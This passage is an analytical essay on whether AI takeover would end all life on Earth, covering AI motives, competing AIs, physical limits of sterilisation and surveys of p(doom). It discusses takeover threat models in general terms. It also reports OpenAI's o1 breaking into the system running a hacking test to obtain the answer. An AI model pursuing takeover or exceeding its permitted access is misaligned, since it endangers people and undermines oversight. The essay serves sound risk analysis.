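The philosopher Émile Torres (2022), in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, called superintelligence "an environmental risk" and, because of the danger to other species, wanted a protest movement like the climate group Extinction Rebellion. According to Torres, the arguments that AI could cause human extinction also imply that it could destroy the whole biosphere. This is true of the arguments from resources and side effects, but not of the argument that people might build a rival AI.

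In one of Torres's examples, an AI told to cure cancer turns the planet into research laboratories. But curing cancer is a goal an AI can complete, and more laboratories would then be useless. The example works only if the AI would take over the whole planet to find the cure a little sooner, or if it would keep building laboratories without limit.

### A little sunlight for Earth

Optimists often point out that the solar system is enormous and Earth is tiny. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth depends on the planet's radius R, 6,371 km, and its distance from the Sun d, about 150 million km:

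πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is 4.5 ten-billionths. An AI with solar collectors all around the Sun could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost nothing.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that an AI would not spare Earth just because Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. If he did, it would be mainly because he wanted to, not because he is rich. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted to keep people alive would not need a large solar system to do it, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

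Yudkowsky is right that an AI would need a motive to spare the Earth, even if doing so took only 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. But with so little to give up, a very weak motive would be enough.

He also acknowledged that his reply assumes at least one AI that wants all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. He expects one mainly for commercial reasons, since a developer whose AI settled for little would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He cited OpenAI's o1, which in a 2024 hacking test found that the program it was meant to attack had failed to start. It got into the system that ran the test, started the program itself and made it return the answer. That is good evidence that training produces persistence, but weak evidence that it produces a desire for unlimited resources, since the task was over once o1 had the answer.

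A gap in the collectors might not be enough to save life on Earth either. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains most of the mass within four light-years. An AI that wanted this mass to build computers might take the Sun apart. It could still light the Earth artificially for the same tiny share of energy, but life would then depend on the AI actively looking after it.

### Slight care, trade and study

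Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, makes the most detailed case that a weak motive would be enough for an AI to spare people. He argues that the main drawback for the AI would be delay. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies move out of reach while an AI waits to set out for them. Greenblatt thinks that moving people into shelters would probably delay it by less than a month. In the discussion below the post, he estimated that sparing the Earth itself would take less than three years and probably less than one. He puts the loss at around a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.

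Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. He attributed 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, about 5 to the struggle for power, and about 4 to a wish to kill people. He called these low-effort notes, and in later comments he raised the figure for industrial expansion alone to about 25 points.

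His 25 percent figure does not apply to the rest of nature. He notes that an AI with only a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep humans in shelters. Most species could therefore be in more danger than people.

One commenter objected that people don't usually spend a small share of their budget on something just because they value it slightly. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit money on apples. If an AI can reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources is a galaxy, so it would spare Earth only if it preferred a living Earth to a galaxy full of whatever else it wanted.

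Greenblatt replied that he means a willingness to give up a small share of one's wealth, however large it turns out to be. People often care like this, and he thinks that even people who try to maximise total welfare would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Nobody knows which kind of caring training would produce, and this matters far more to the outcome than exactly how much an AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight.

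Humans, the only example of an intelligent species, offer some hope. Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI trained on human writing might be similarly willing to preserve other life, just as people would probably save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from dying out if doing so took almost no resources.

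Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that slight care from an AI would protect living things. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they point out that even conservationists might remove malaria-carrying mosquitoes and painful parasites from nature if they could. An AI that liked humans or forests might likewise alter them to suit its other preferences.

Humans might instead offer something in return for being left alone. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. But as Yudkowsky notes, the law assumes that both parties continue to exist. If an AI could get 100 units of output from a field by covering it with solar panels, and the people who farm it could offer goods worth 5, the AI would gain something by trading with them but 95 more by taking the field. Similarly, many horses went to glue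 factories after the car arrived because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other. They propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that both sides would have profitable trade to lose. This could help while humans still have some bargaining power, but it would help much less against an AI that nobody can stop. It would not directly protect wild species, which can't make contracts.

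An AI might also keep life for study. Earth has the only known living things, and destroying them would destroy information that the AI could not be sure of recovering. But it might need only genetic records, frozen samples or a few enclosed habitats. Forests and whales could then still be lost, though a single living colony of bacteria would be enough to prevent the loss of all life.

### If the AI values nature but not people

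An AI might learn to value wild nature from the many human texts that praise it. Such an AI could see people as the main threat to other species and kill them all. Premise 5 would then be false, because other life would survive even though humans were extinct.

An AI would need a somewhat stronger motive to preserve the Earth than to keep only people alive. According to Greenblatt, preserving the Earth would take more resources than sheltering people, though still very few. A commenter added that an AI that cared equally about people, whales and chimpanzees would need far more, because it would have to preserve the ecosystems that all of them depend on.

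The outcome also depends on which parts of nature the AI values. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that values nearly all life forms equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Life would continue in that scenario, even if lions died out.

### If the AI cannot leave Earth

The sunlight argument fails for an AI that has only Earth's resources. The sunlight reaching Earth is then all the solar power available to it, instead of 4.5 ten-billionths, and leaving half the planet to nature could mean giving up half of that power.

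If this AI ran entirely on the sunlight that reaches Earth, its waste heat would be limited. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, covering the whole planet with perfectly black solar panels would warm it by about 27 °C. This is well short of the 42 °C of warming at which the planet would start to lose its water, but plants under the panels would have no light. Fusion power would remove that limit, and the AI might stop only when its machines became too hard to cool. Many machines can tolerate temperatures that would kill most animals.

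An AI that expects to reach space soon would lose little by sparing Earth if it were willing to wait a year or so. An impatient AI would not wait, and neither would one whose goal concerned Earth itself, such as turning the planet into a giant data centre, a possibility Christiano mentions.

### If several AIs compete

An AI with no rivals that waits a month to protect Earth loses less than a billionth of its eventual resources. But if two AIs are racing for the same resources and a month's lead decides who gets them, the one that waits may lose nearly everything. Christiano thought in 2023 that conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The resulting rush to build factories would endanger other species too.

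The AIs would not have to fight humanity to destroy it. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how automated industries could gradually form an economy that can sustain itself without people. That economy's pollution, use of resources or armed conflicts could then kill humanity. Pollution and the loss of resources would also threaten many other species.

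Guive Assadi is more hopeful, arguing in *The case for AI property rights* that if AIs depend on a shared system of property, none of them will want to make seizing property normal, because each could be the next victim. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect each other's property and still take ours, just as a farmer who takes a hen's eggs isn't assumed to steal from the neighbours. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds before making a deal, which people cannot do.

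Having several AIs could still help other species if just one of them valued a living Earth. Since the planet is a small part of what the AIs could share, that AI might offer the others something in return for leaving it alone. The deal would protect Earth only if the AIs could make agreements that none of them would gain by breaking.

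## What it would take to kill all life on Earth

An AI with a reason to destroy living things would also need the means, and these depend on how much it would have to destroy. There are four grades of destruction:

- *Collapse of civilisation.* Governments, trade and industry break down worldwide, but enough people survive to rebuild.
- *Human extinction.* Every human dies, whatever happens to other species.
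- *End of complex life.* Every animal and plant dies, and only microbes remain.
- *Loss of all life.* The microbes die too.

No natural event has gone beyond the first two. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone, reports that five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years each killed more than 75 percent of species. Animals and plants recovered each time. Most published risk assessments stop at human extinction, so much less research covers what it would take to kill everything else.

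### Why microbes would survive almost anything

Killing all life would be much harder than causing the other grades of loss because microbes live deep underground. *Paleo-Rock-Hosted Life on Earth and the Search on Mars* gives one estimate of 7 × 10²⁹ to 11 × 10²⁹ cells, spread across continental rock, ocean crust and seafloor sediment. *Trends and future challenges in sampling the deep terrestrial biosphere* mentions microbes in groundwater 3.6 km down in South African gold mines and others under almost 4 km of Antarctic ice. Nobody knows how deep life goes, but the limit probably depends on heat and water.

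One microbe species can grow at 122 °C, the record for growth, and another can survive at 130 °C or more, according to *The Adaptability of Life on Earth and the Diversity of Planetary Habitats*. No organism is likely to survive much higher temperatures, because DNA falls apart in water above about 150 °C. Researchers have also found active microbes at up to about 120 °C in deeply buried sediment off Japan. *Rapid metabolism fosters microbial survival in the deep, hot subseafloor biosphere* reports that these microbes live on chemicals that the heat releases from old organic matter, and seem to spend most of their energy repairing heat damage.

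Rock typically gets about 25 °C hotter with each kilometre of depth. Where the surface is 15 °C, the rock reaches 122 °C a little over 4 km down. To kill everything, a disaster would have to affect the whole layer above that depth, under both the continents and the oceans.

Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, worked out what kind of event in space could sterilise a planet like Earth. Their test organism was the tardigrade, an animal about half a millimetre long that can survive a few minutes at 150 °C and roughly a thousand times the radiation that would kill a person. They ruled out most ways of killing it:

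- *Radiation.* Water absorbs it so well that any burst strong enough to kill tardigrades more than a few metres down would boil the ocean first.
- *Loss of the atmosphere.* This would take more energy than boiling the oceans, and the remaining water would evaporate to form a new atmosphere.
- *Darkness.* Life around volcanic vents in the deep sea would carry on without sunlight.
- *Acid.* It is unlikely to spread through the whole deep ocean.

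That left heat. To warm all the water in the oceans by 100 °C would take

1.35 × 10²¹ kg × 4,184 joules per kg per °C × 100 °C ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules.

Once the oceans reached boiling point, turning them to steam would take about five times as much energy as heating them had. To heat them to boiling point, an asteroid would have to weigh at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kg, more than a thousand times as much as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Only 19 known asteroids are that heavy. An exploding star would have to be about 30 times closer than the nearest star other than the Sun.

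Earlier work concluded that gamma-ray bursts, which are jets of intense radiation from space, happen often enough in much of our galaxy to eradicate life there. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) contrasts this with the finding by Sloan and colleagues that the hardiest organisms would survive unless the burst was close enough to boil the oceans. Both could be right if the earlier work describes the end of complex life rather than all life.

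The 100 °C threshold is, if anything, too low for the loss of all life, since some microbes would still grow in an ocean that hot. But Sloan and colleagues considered only natural disasters, such as an exploding star, which does its damage once. An AI could keep searching for survivors and try again to kill them.

### What RAND found about human extinction

Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* is an account by Michael Vermeer of a 2025 study that he led at RAND. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They considered three means:

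- *Nuclear war* would most likely leave survivors. People are too numerous and too spread out for the world's 12,000 or so warheads to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.
- *Engineered disease* was a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The main obstacle for an AI would be communities that isolated themselves.
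- *Climate change* from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people produce each year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans.

Vermeer's team concluded that to succeed, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps by accident, but he does not think this justifies stopping AI development.

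The first requirement is doubtful. Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable for the three means his team studied. His claim doesn't cover an AI that kills people as a side effect of transforming the planet, a possibility that ÓhÉigeartaigh includes.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors rarely have to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly 0.01 percent. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then kill the rest by any method and over any period. This is a good reply to RAND's estimate of how hard extinction would be, because the obstacles RAND described depend on people still being free to isolate themselves and fight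 back. It does not show that an AI would want to kill the survivors.

### War and disease beyond humans

Nuclear war could do great harm to other species, mainly because soot from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one study in which a war between the United States and Russia kills more than five billion people, mostly through famine, and another that predicts much less soot and milder effects. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that the disagreement continues.

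The most thorough review of the wider damage is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested. Its largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads. In the worst cases it cites, sea life loses up to half of the light it uses for photosynthesis. On land, some species could die out locally while others spread into abandoned fields. These effects are highly uncertain, partly because most ecological models describe gradual warming rather than sudden cooling. The review does not cover radioactive fallout.

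None of this would come close to killing all life. If each of the world's 12,000 warheads released as much energy as a million tonnes of TNT, which is more than most of them would, the total would be about 5 × 10¹⁹ joules. Heating the oceans by 100 °C would take about ten million times as much energy.

A disease usually threatens far fewer species than a nuclear war does. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 percent of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. An engineered human disease could therefore be one of the most dangerous routes to human extinction and still leave nearly all other life unharmed. Crop diseases could make things worse for people, but they would kill only some plants.

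The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions of them. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop bacteria built from the opposite, mirror-image versions. They could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", and they thought countermeasures would probably not reverse the spread.

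The 38 researchers include several who had long hoped to create such organisms, and most were sceptical of the danger at first. That makes their warning more credible, though they call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and nobody has made a mirror bacterium to test it. The World Health Organization also takes the concern seriously, and its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes possible infections across much of multicellular life and irreversible ecological disruption. According to a report quoted by The Debrief, the loss of a few key species could disrupt whole ecosystems.

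Mirror bacteria are the best-documented biological threat to animals and plants as well as people. But the warnings about infection cover only "a substantial fraction" of animals and plants, and they don't extend to single-celled life such as the microbes in deep rock. Mirror bacteria would also be alive themselves, so the Earth would not be lifeless even if they somehow replaced everything else.

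### Oxygen, darkness and self-copying machines

Removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, as an AI does in Russell's example, would be an enormous undertaking. The air contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg of oxygen, and burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about a thousandth of it. Removing the rest by rusting iron would take around 2.8 × 10¹⁸ kg of iron, or about 1.5 million years of steel production at the present rate. The AI would also have to stop plants and algae from making more oxygen.

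Removing the oxygen from the air could end complex life, but not all life. People and nearly all other animals would suffocate, and plants would die because they also need oxygen. Many microbes would survive. Some can't use oxygen at all, and microbes lived on Earth for more than a billion years before the air contained much of it.

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could freeze the Earth's surface, but the planet's interior would stay hot. Sloan and colleagues thought life on a planet that had lost its star could continue around volcanic vents until the heat ran out, on the order of a billion years later.

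Some writers have worried about machines that make copies of themselves from whatever is around them. Starting from a single one-gram machine, their total mass would match the dry mass of all living things, roughly 10¹⁵ kg, after about 60 doublings, or two months at one doubling a day. But bacteria can double much faster, and they haven't covered the planet because they run short of food and energy and are eaten by other organisms. Machines might escape predators, but they would still need energy and materials.

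To kill all life, self-copying machines would also have to search the top four kilometres of the planet's crust, which weigh about five million times as much as everything alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of building things atom by atom, among technologies that have been theorised but not developed. Nobody can say how far such machines could spread until someone shows that they can work outside a laboratory.

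An accident in particle physics is the only proposed route that could kill everything without a vast industry. Some people have feared that an experiment could create a black hole or an exotic form of matter that converts ordinary matter on contact, or even change the structure of space itself. The review by ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the best-supported theories put the risk from experiments we can now perform at zero. It is also somewhat reassuring that particles from space often collide with far more energy than those in our machines, without any catastrophe. An AI might run experiments that have no natural equivalent, but there is no evidence that any of them would be dangerous.

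### How much waste heat would sterilise the planet?

Waste heat is the clearest way an AI could kill all life using known physics. It requires only an industry that never stops growing, without any weapon or hostile intent.

People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times as much. Human power use would reach that level after about 12.6 doublings. If an industry generated that much power from nuclear fusion, the planet would have to get rid of twice as much heat as it does today.

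A planet does this by radiating heat into space, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, the Earth now radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (−18 °C). To radiate twice as much, it would have to warm to

255 × 2^¼ ≈ 303 kelvin, or 30 °C.

The surface is warmer than this because greenhouse gases trap some of the heat. If the greenhouse effect did not change, the surface would warm by the same proportion, from 288 kelvin to about 342 kelvin (69 °C). Most animals and plants would die, but many microbes would survive.

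To reach 122 °C, or 395 kelvin, the surface would have to radiate (395 / 288)⁴ ≈ 3.54 times as much heat as it does now. Sunlight provides 1 of those 3.54 parts, so machines would have to provide the other 2.54:

2.54 × 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.05 × 10¹⁷ watts.

This is about 15,300 times present energy use, or 13.9 doublings.

But the greenhouse effect would strengthen as the planet warmed, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam expect the planet to start losing its water, a state called a *moist greenhouse*, at 42 °C of warming, give or take about 10 °C. By their formula, reaching that point would take between 11.6 and 12.5 doublings.

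A *runaway greenhouse* would be more violent. An atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate only a limited amount of heat, however hot the surface gets. If the planet absorbs more than this, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated. The limit is around 300 watts per square metre, and the Earth now absorbs about 240. Waste heat would supply the other 60 after energy use had doubled about 10.6 times. Dry regions let more heat escape, so the threshold could be higher.

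| Energy use, compared with today | Doublings | Average surface temperature if the greenhouse effect stays the same | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 times | 10.6 | 31 °C | A runaway greenhouse may begin |
| 4,300 times | 12.1 | 57 °C | A moist greenhouse begins |
| 6,000 times | 12.6 | 69 °C | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight |
| 15,300 times | 13.9 | 122 °C | The surface passes the highest known temperature for growth |

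The runaway greenhouse would therefore probably start well before waste heat alone raised the surface temperature to 122 °C. Sloan and colleagues estimated that a runaway greenhouse could reduce the energy needed to sterilise a planet by a factor of about 100.

Detailed climate simulations predict that waste heat will warm heavily industrialised regions by 0.44 to 0.54 °C in 2100, somewhat more than the 0.36 °C given by the formula. Balbi and Lingam conclude that an Earth-like planet would lose its liquid water in less than a thousand years even if energy use grew by only 1 percent a year.

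The number of doublings doesn't measure how long the planet would take to heat up. At 3.05 × 10¹⁷ watts, heating the oceans by 100 °C would take almost 60 years, even if no heat escaped. Rock conducts heat so slowly that heat takes on the order of 10,000 years to spread through one kilometre and more than 100,000 years to reach a depth of 3.6 km. The deepest microbes could therefore outlive everything on the surface by a very long time.

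The industry would also have to keep running while the oceans boiled. Sunlight alone is below the runaway limit, so the planet might cool again if the machines failed early enough. Solar panels on the ground could not heat the planet this much, so the AI would need fusion or another energy source on Earth, or mirrors and panels in space that sent extra energy to the ground.

An AI with that much industry in space could kill everything more directly by taking the Earth apart for materials. Overcoming the planet's gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules. The sunlight the Earth absorbs would take about 65 million years to supply that much energy, but the Sun gives it off in about eight days. Few known methods would be as certain to kill every microbe, though no one who controlled only the Earth could use this one.

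### Which dangers a race could bring sooner

Some of these routes require a superintelligence with an enormous industry, while people could cause others with technology that exists or may soon exist. The table shows the worst result that present evidence supports for each:

| Route | Worst supported result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Collapse of civilisation, with human extinction unlikely | Weapons that already exist |
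| Engineered disease | Human extinction | Advanced biology |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Human extinction and the loss of many animals and plants | Major scientific advances |
| Potent greenhouse gases | Human extinction and the loss of many other species | A large chemical industry |
| Removal of oxygen | End of complex life | An industry far larger than today's |
| Waste heat | Loss of all life | Thousands of times today's energy use, kept up for a very long time |
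| Taking the planet apart | Loss of all life | An industry spread across the solar system |

I have left out self-copying machines and physics accidents, because nobody knows whether either is possible.

The first step could be a war between great powers, one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman saw in a race. One side might attack because it feared the other was about to gain a decisive lead. An AI might also start a war by deceiving people. According to Geo News, Russell told AFP that a future system could hack into early warning systems to convince people to launch nuclear weapons.

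Misuse of biology could come just as soon. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), two RAND researchers argue that today's models already make biological weapons more likely. They think safety assessments understate the risk by assuming that making these weapons depends on practical skills a model cannot teach. A company that rushes a release has less time to test whether its safeguards work.

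Mirror bacteria could do more harm to other species than any other danger that doesn't require superintelligence. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that creating them was at least a decade away, and several American funders have since ruled out funding such work, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. AI that sped up science could shorten that time, though biology would probably speed up less than software. A ban would have to be in place before the remaining obstacles were gone.

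Several disasters together could also cause human extinction, even if none of them could alone. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a world recovering from one catastrophe would be less able to deal with the next, though he still considers human extinction a very high bar. A race could thus plausibly lead to the extinction of humans and many other species without any AI escaping control, but no known combination of war and disease would kill the microbes under the sea floor.

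### Means that nobody can name

The obvious objection to premise 5 is that no present technology could kill all life. The usual reply, which Russell made with his comparison to chimpanzees, is that a superintelligence may find a way to do it that people cannot think of.

The reply has some historical support. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. He says nobody knows of one yet, but AI could quickly find recipes that people alone would take centuries to discover or would never discover.

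The reply is fairly strong for human extinction. RAND's team already found plausible routes, and an AI that had taken control would have plenty of time to deal with the survivors. It might need only a modest improvement on methods people can already imagine. That makes it less important that the Existential Risk Observatory's post gave no concrete example, as one commenter complained.

The reply is much weaker for the loss of all life, where the main obstacle is physical rather than a lack of ideas. Nielsen accepts that even a superintelligence would be subject to the laws of physics, and no amount of intelligence reduces the energy needed to heat an ocean. A method that didn't use heat would have to find and kill microbes throughout several kilometres of rock. People are vastly more intelligent than microbes, yet they have deliberately eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and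 the cattle disease rinderpest. A superintelligence could do far better, but its intelligence alone would not make it easy to reach every microbe.

A superintelligence might discover ways to kill all life that we don't know about, but it might also discover how to get everything it wants without harming the Earth. We therefore can't rule out the loss of all life, but our ignorance gives us no reason to expect it.

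The case for expecting all life to end is stronger if it relies on industrial growth instead of an unknown weapon. Under known physics, an AI could sterilise the planet by producing enough waste heat or by taking the Earth apart. Both would require it to keep expanding far beyond the point at which humans and most other species had died. Waste heat would also require it to keep expanding on an increasingly hot planet when it could move its machines into space.

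## How likely experts and forecasters think the disaster is

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no past record from which to calculate the danger. The published figures are personal judgements, often called *p(doom)*. "Doom" can mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or a disaster that most people survive, so two people who both say 10 percent may be referring to quite different outcomes.

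### What the surveys found

The newest forecasts of a very large AI disaster are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. The panel also has 60 *superforecasters*, people with a record of very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of all people die within five years. The experts' median answers were:

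| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary gives no response rate. Forecasters considered the catastrophe five times as likely by 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030, if AI progress is rapid. This fits the argument that speed is dangerous, and many forecasters wrote that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. But AI is also far more capable in the rapid scenario, so the comparison can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of greater capability.

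A disaster that kills 10 percent of humanity would kill about 800 million people and leave more than seven billion alive. In the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, forecasters estimated the chances of both a catastrophe of that size and human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. About 30 AI experts gave a median of 12 percent for AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100, and 3 percent for AI causing extinction. The medians for the 88 superforecasters were 2.1 percent and 0.38 percent. If LEAP's experts divided their 10 percent in the same proportion as the earlier experts, extinction would account for about 2.5 percentage points of it.

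*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives much higher probabilities, but for much less severe outcomes. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to have "catastrophic" results by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The average answer was at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks. Competition between developers was among the five risks with the most severe expected harm, which gives premise 1 some support.

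In that study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a 20 percent chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people within five years. Readers of that summary could easily miss that an event could meet the study's threshold without killing anyone.

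The most often quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One question was about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is so much higher because some people gave very large figures. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, points out in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question all had medians of 5 or 10 percent, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. However, the result combines extinction with outcomes in which people survive.

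Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. When organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about the risk. The survey went to 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 (10 percent) replied. They rated their agreement with statements instead of giving probabilities. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated.

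Respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can switch off and those who saw it as an agent that will want to preserve itself. The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Field suggests that better explanations would help, but the causation could run the other way, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about the subject.

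More than half of the AI researchers surveyed in autumn 2026 favour slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Someone could hold this policy view whether they put the risk at 2 percent or 50 percent.

None of these surveys included a question about the loss of all life. Their estimates can still set an upper limit for it, because the death of all life would include human extinction. A consistent estimate would probably be far lower, because microbes deep in the crust would be much harder to kill than humans.

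### Personal estimates

Individual researchers' estimates differ even more than the surveys do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10 to 20 percent for Hinton up to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks the chance is effectively zero. Many of them give no time span, and they don't all mean the same event. Four well-known estimates show the problem:

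| Who | Estimate | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Paul Christiano (2026) | "High risk", without a number | AI takeover | Three years |
| Toby Ord (2020) | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | A hundred years |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Doom from AI | None given |

Hubinger and Ord both put the risk at 10 percent, but Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and Ord's covers a century. If the risk were steady, that would be about 1 percent a year for Hubinger and 0.1 percent a year for Ord, and Hubinger's rate would add up to about 65 percent over a century. The real risk probably wouldn't be steady, since most of it would come around the time somebody built a superintelligence.

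The estimates also concern different events. An *existential catastrophe*, in Ord's sense, destroys humanity's long-term potential, and extinction is only one way to do that. Even specialists confuse the two. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, presents Ord's figures as probabilities of human extinction by 2100.

Christiano's warnings concern a different event, an AI takeover, which people could survive. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). By November he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). The second warning sounds stronger, but neither gives a probability, so it is hard to tell how much his view had changed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an earlier figure of 46 percent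 for him, but without an event or date it doesn't help measure the change.

Comparing two estimates can still reveal a disagreement. Greenblatt guessed that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction. If he is right, and Hubinger's 10 percent comes mainly from takeover, the chance of a takeover within ten years would have to be above 40 percent. Someone who finds that too high would have to conclude that Hubinger's figure is too high or Greenblatt's is too low.

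Of the four, only Yudkowsky has also said that he expects all biological life to die. The other three estimates are about people.

### Combining the five premises

If the five premises are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. People who disagree modestly about each premise can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

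The premises are not independent, though. For example, companies that are racing hard are more likely to automate AI research early and to skimp on tests. The chance that all the premises are true is therefore the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI is by nature hard to control and quick to improve, in which case each premise is 90 percent likely. Otherwise each is 10 percent likely. Each premise on its own still has a 50 percent chance, but the chance that all five are true is now

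0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30 percent.

This probability is almost ten times what it would be if the premises were independent. In the extreme case, where the five premises are either all true or all false, the probability that all are true is 50 percent.

Field's two clusters are what one would expect if people see the premises as linked in this way. But the clusters are evidence only about people's beliefs, and the facts might be less closely connected.

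Some connections lower the total. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Some of the forecasters expected such events to serve as warnings and bring protective laws before anything much worse happened. If they are right, visible danger from fast progress would make the race less likely to continue. Tan's model gives a reason to doubt this, because in the model a warning helps only if it leads to liability or prize-sharing.

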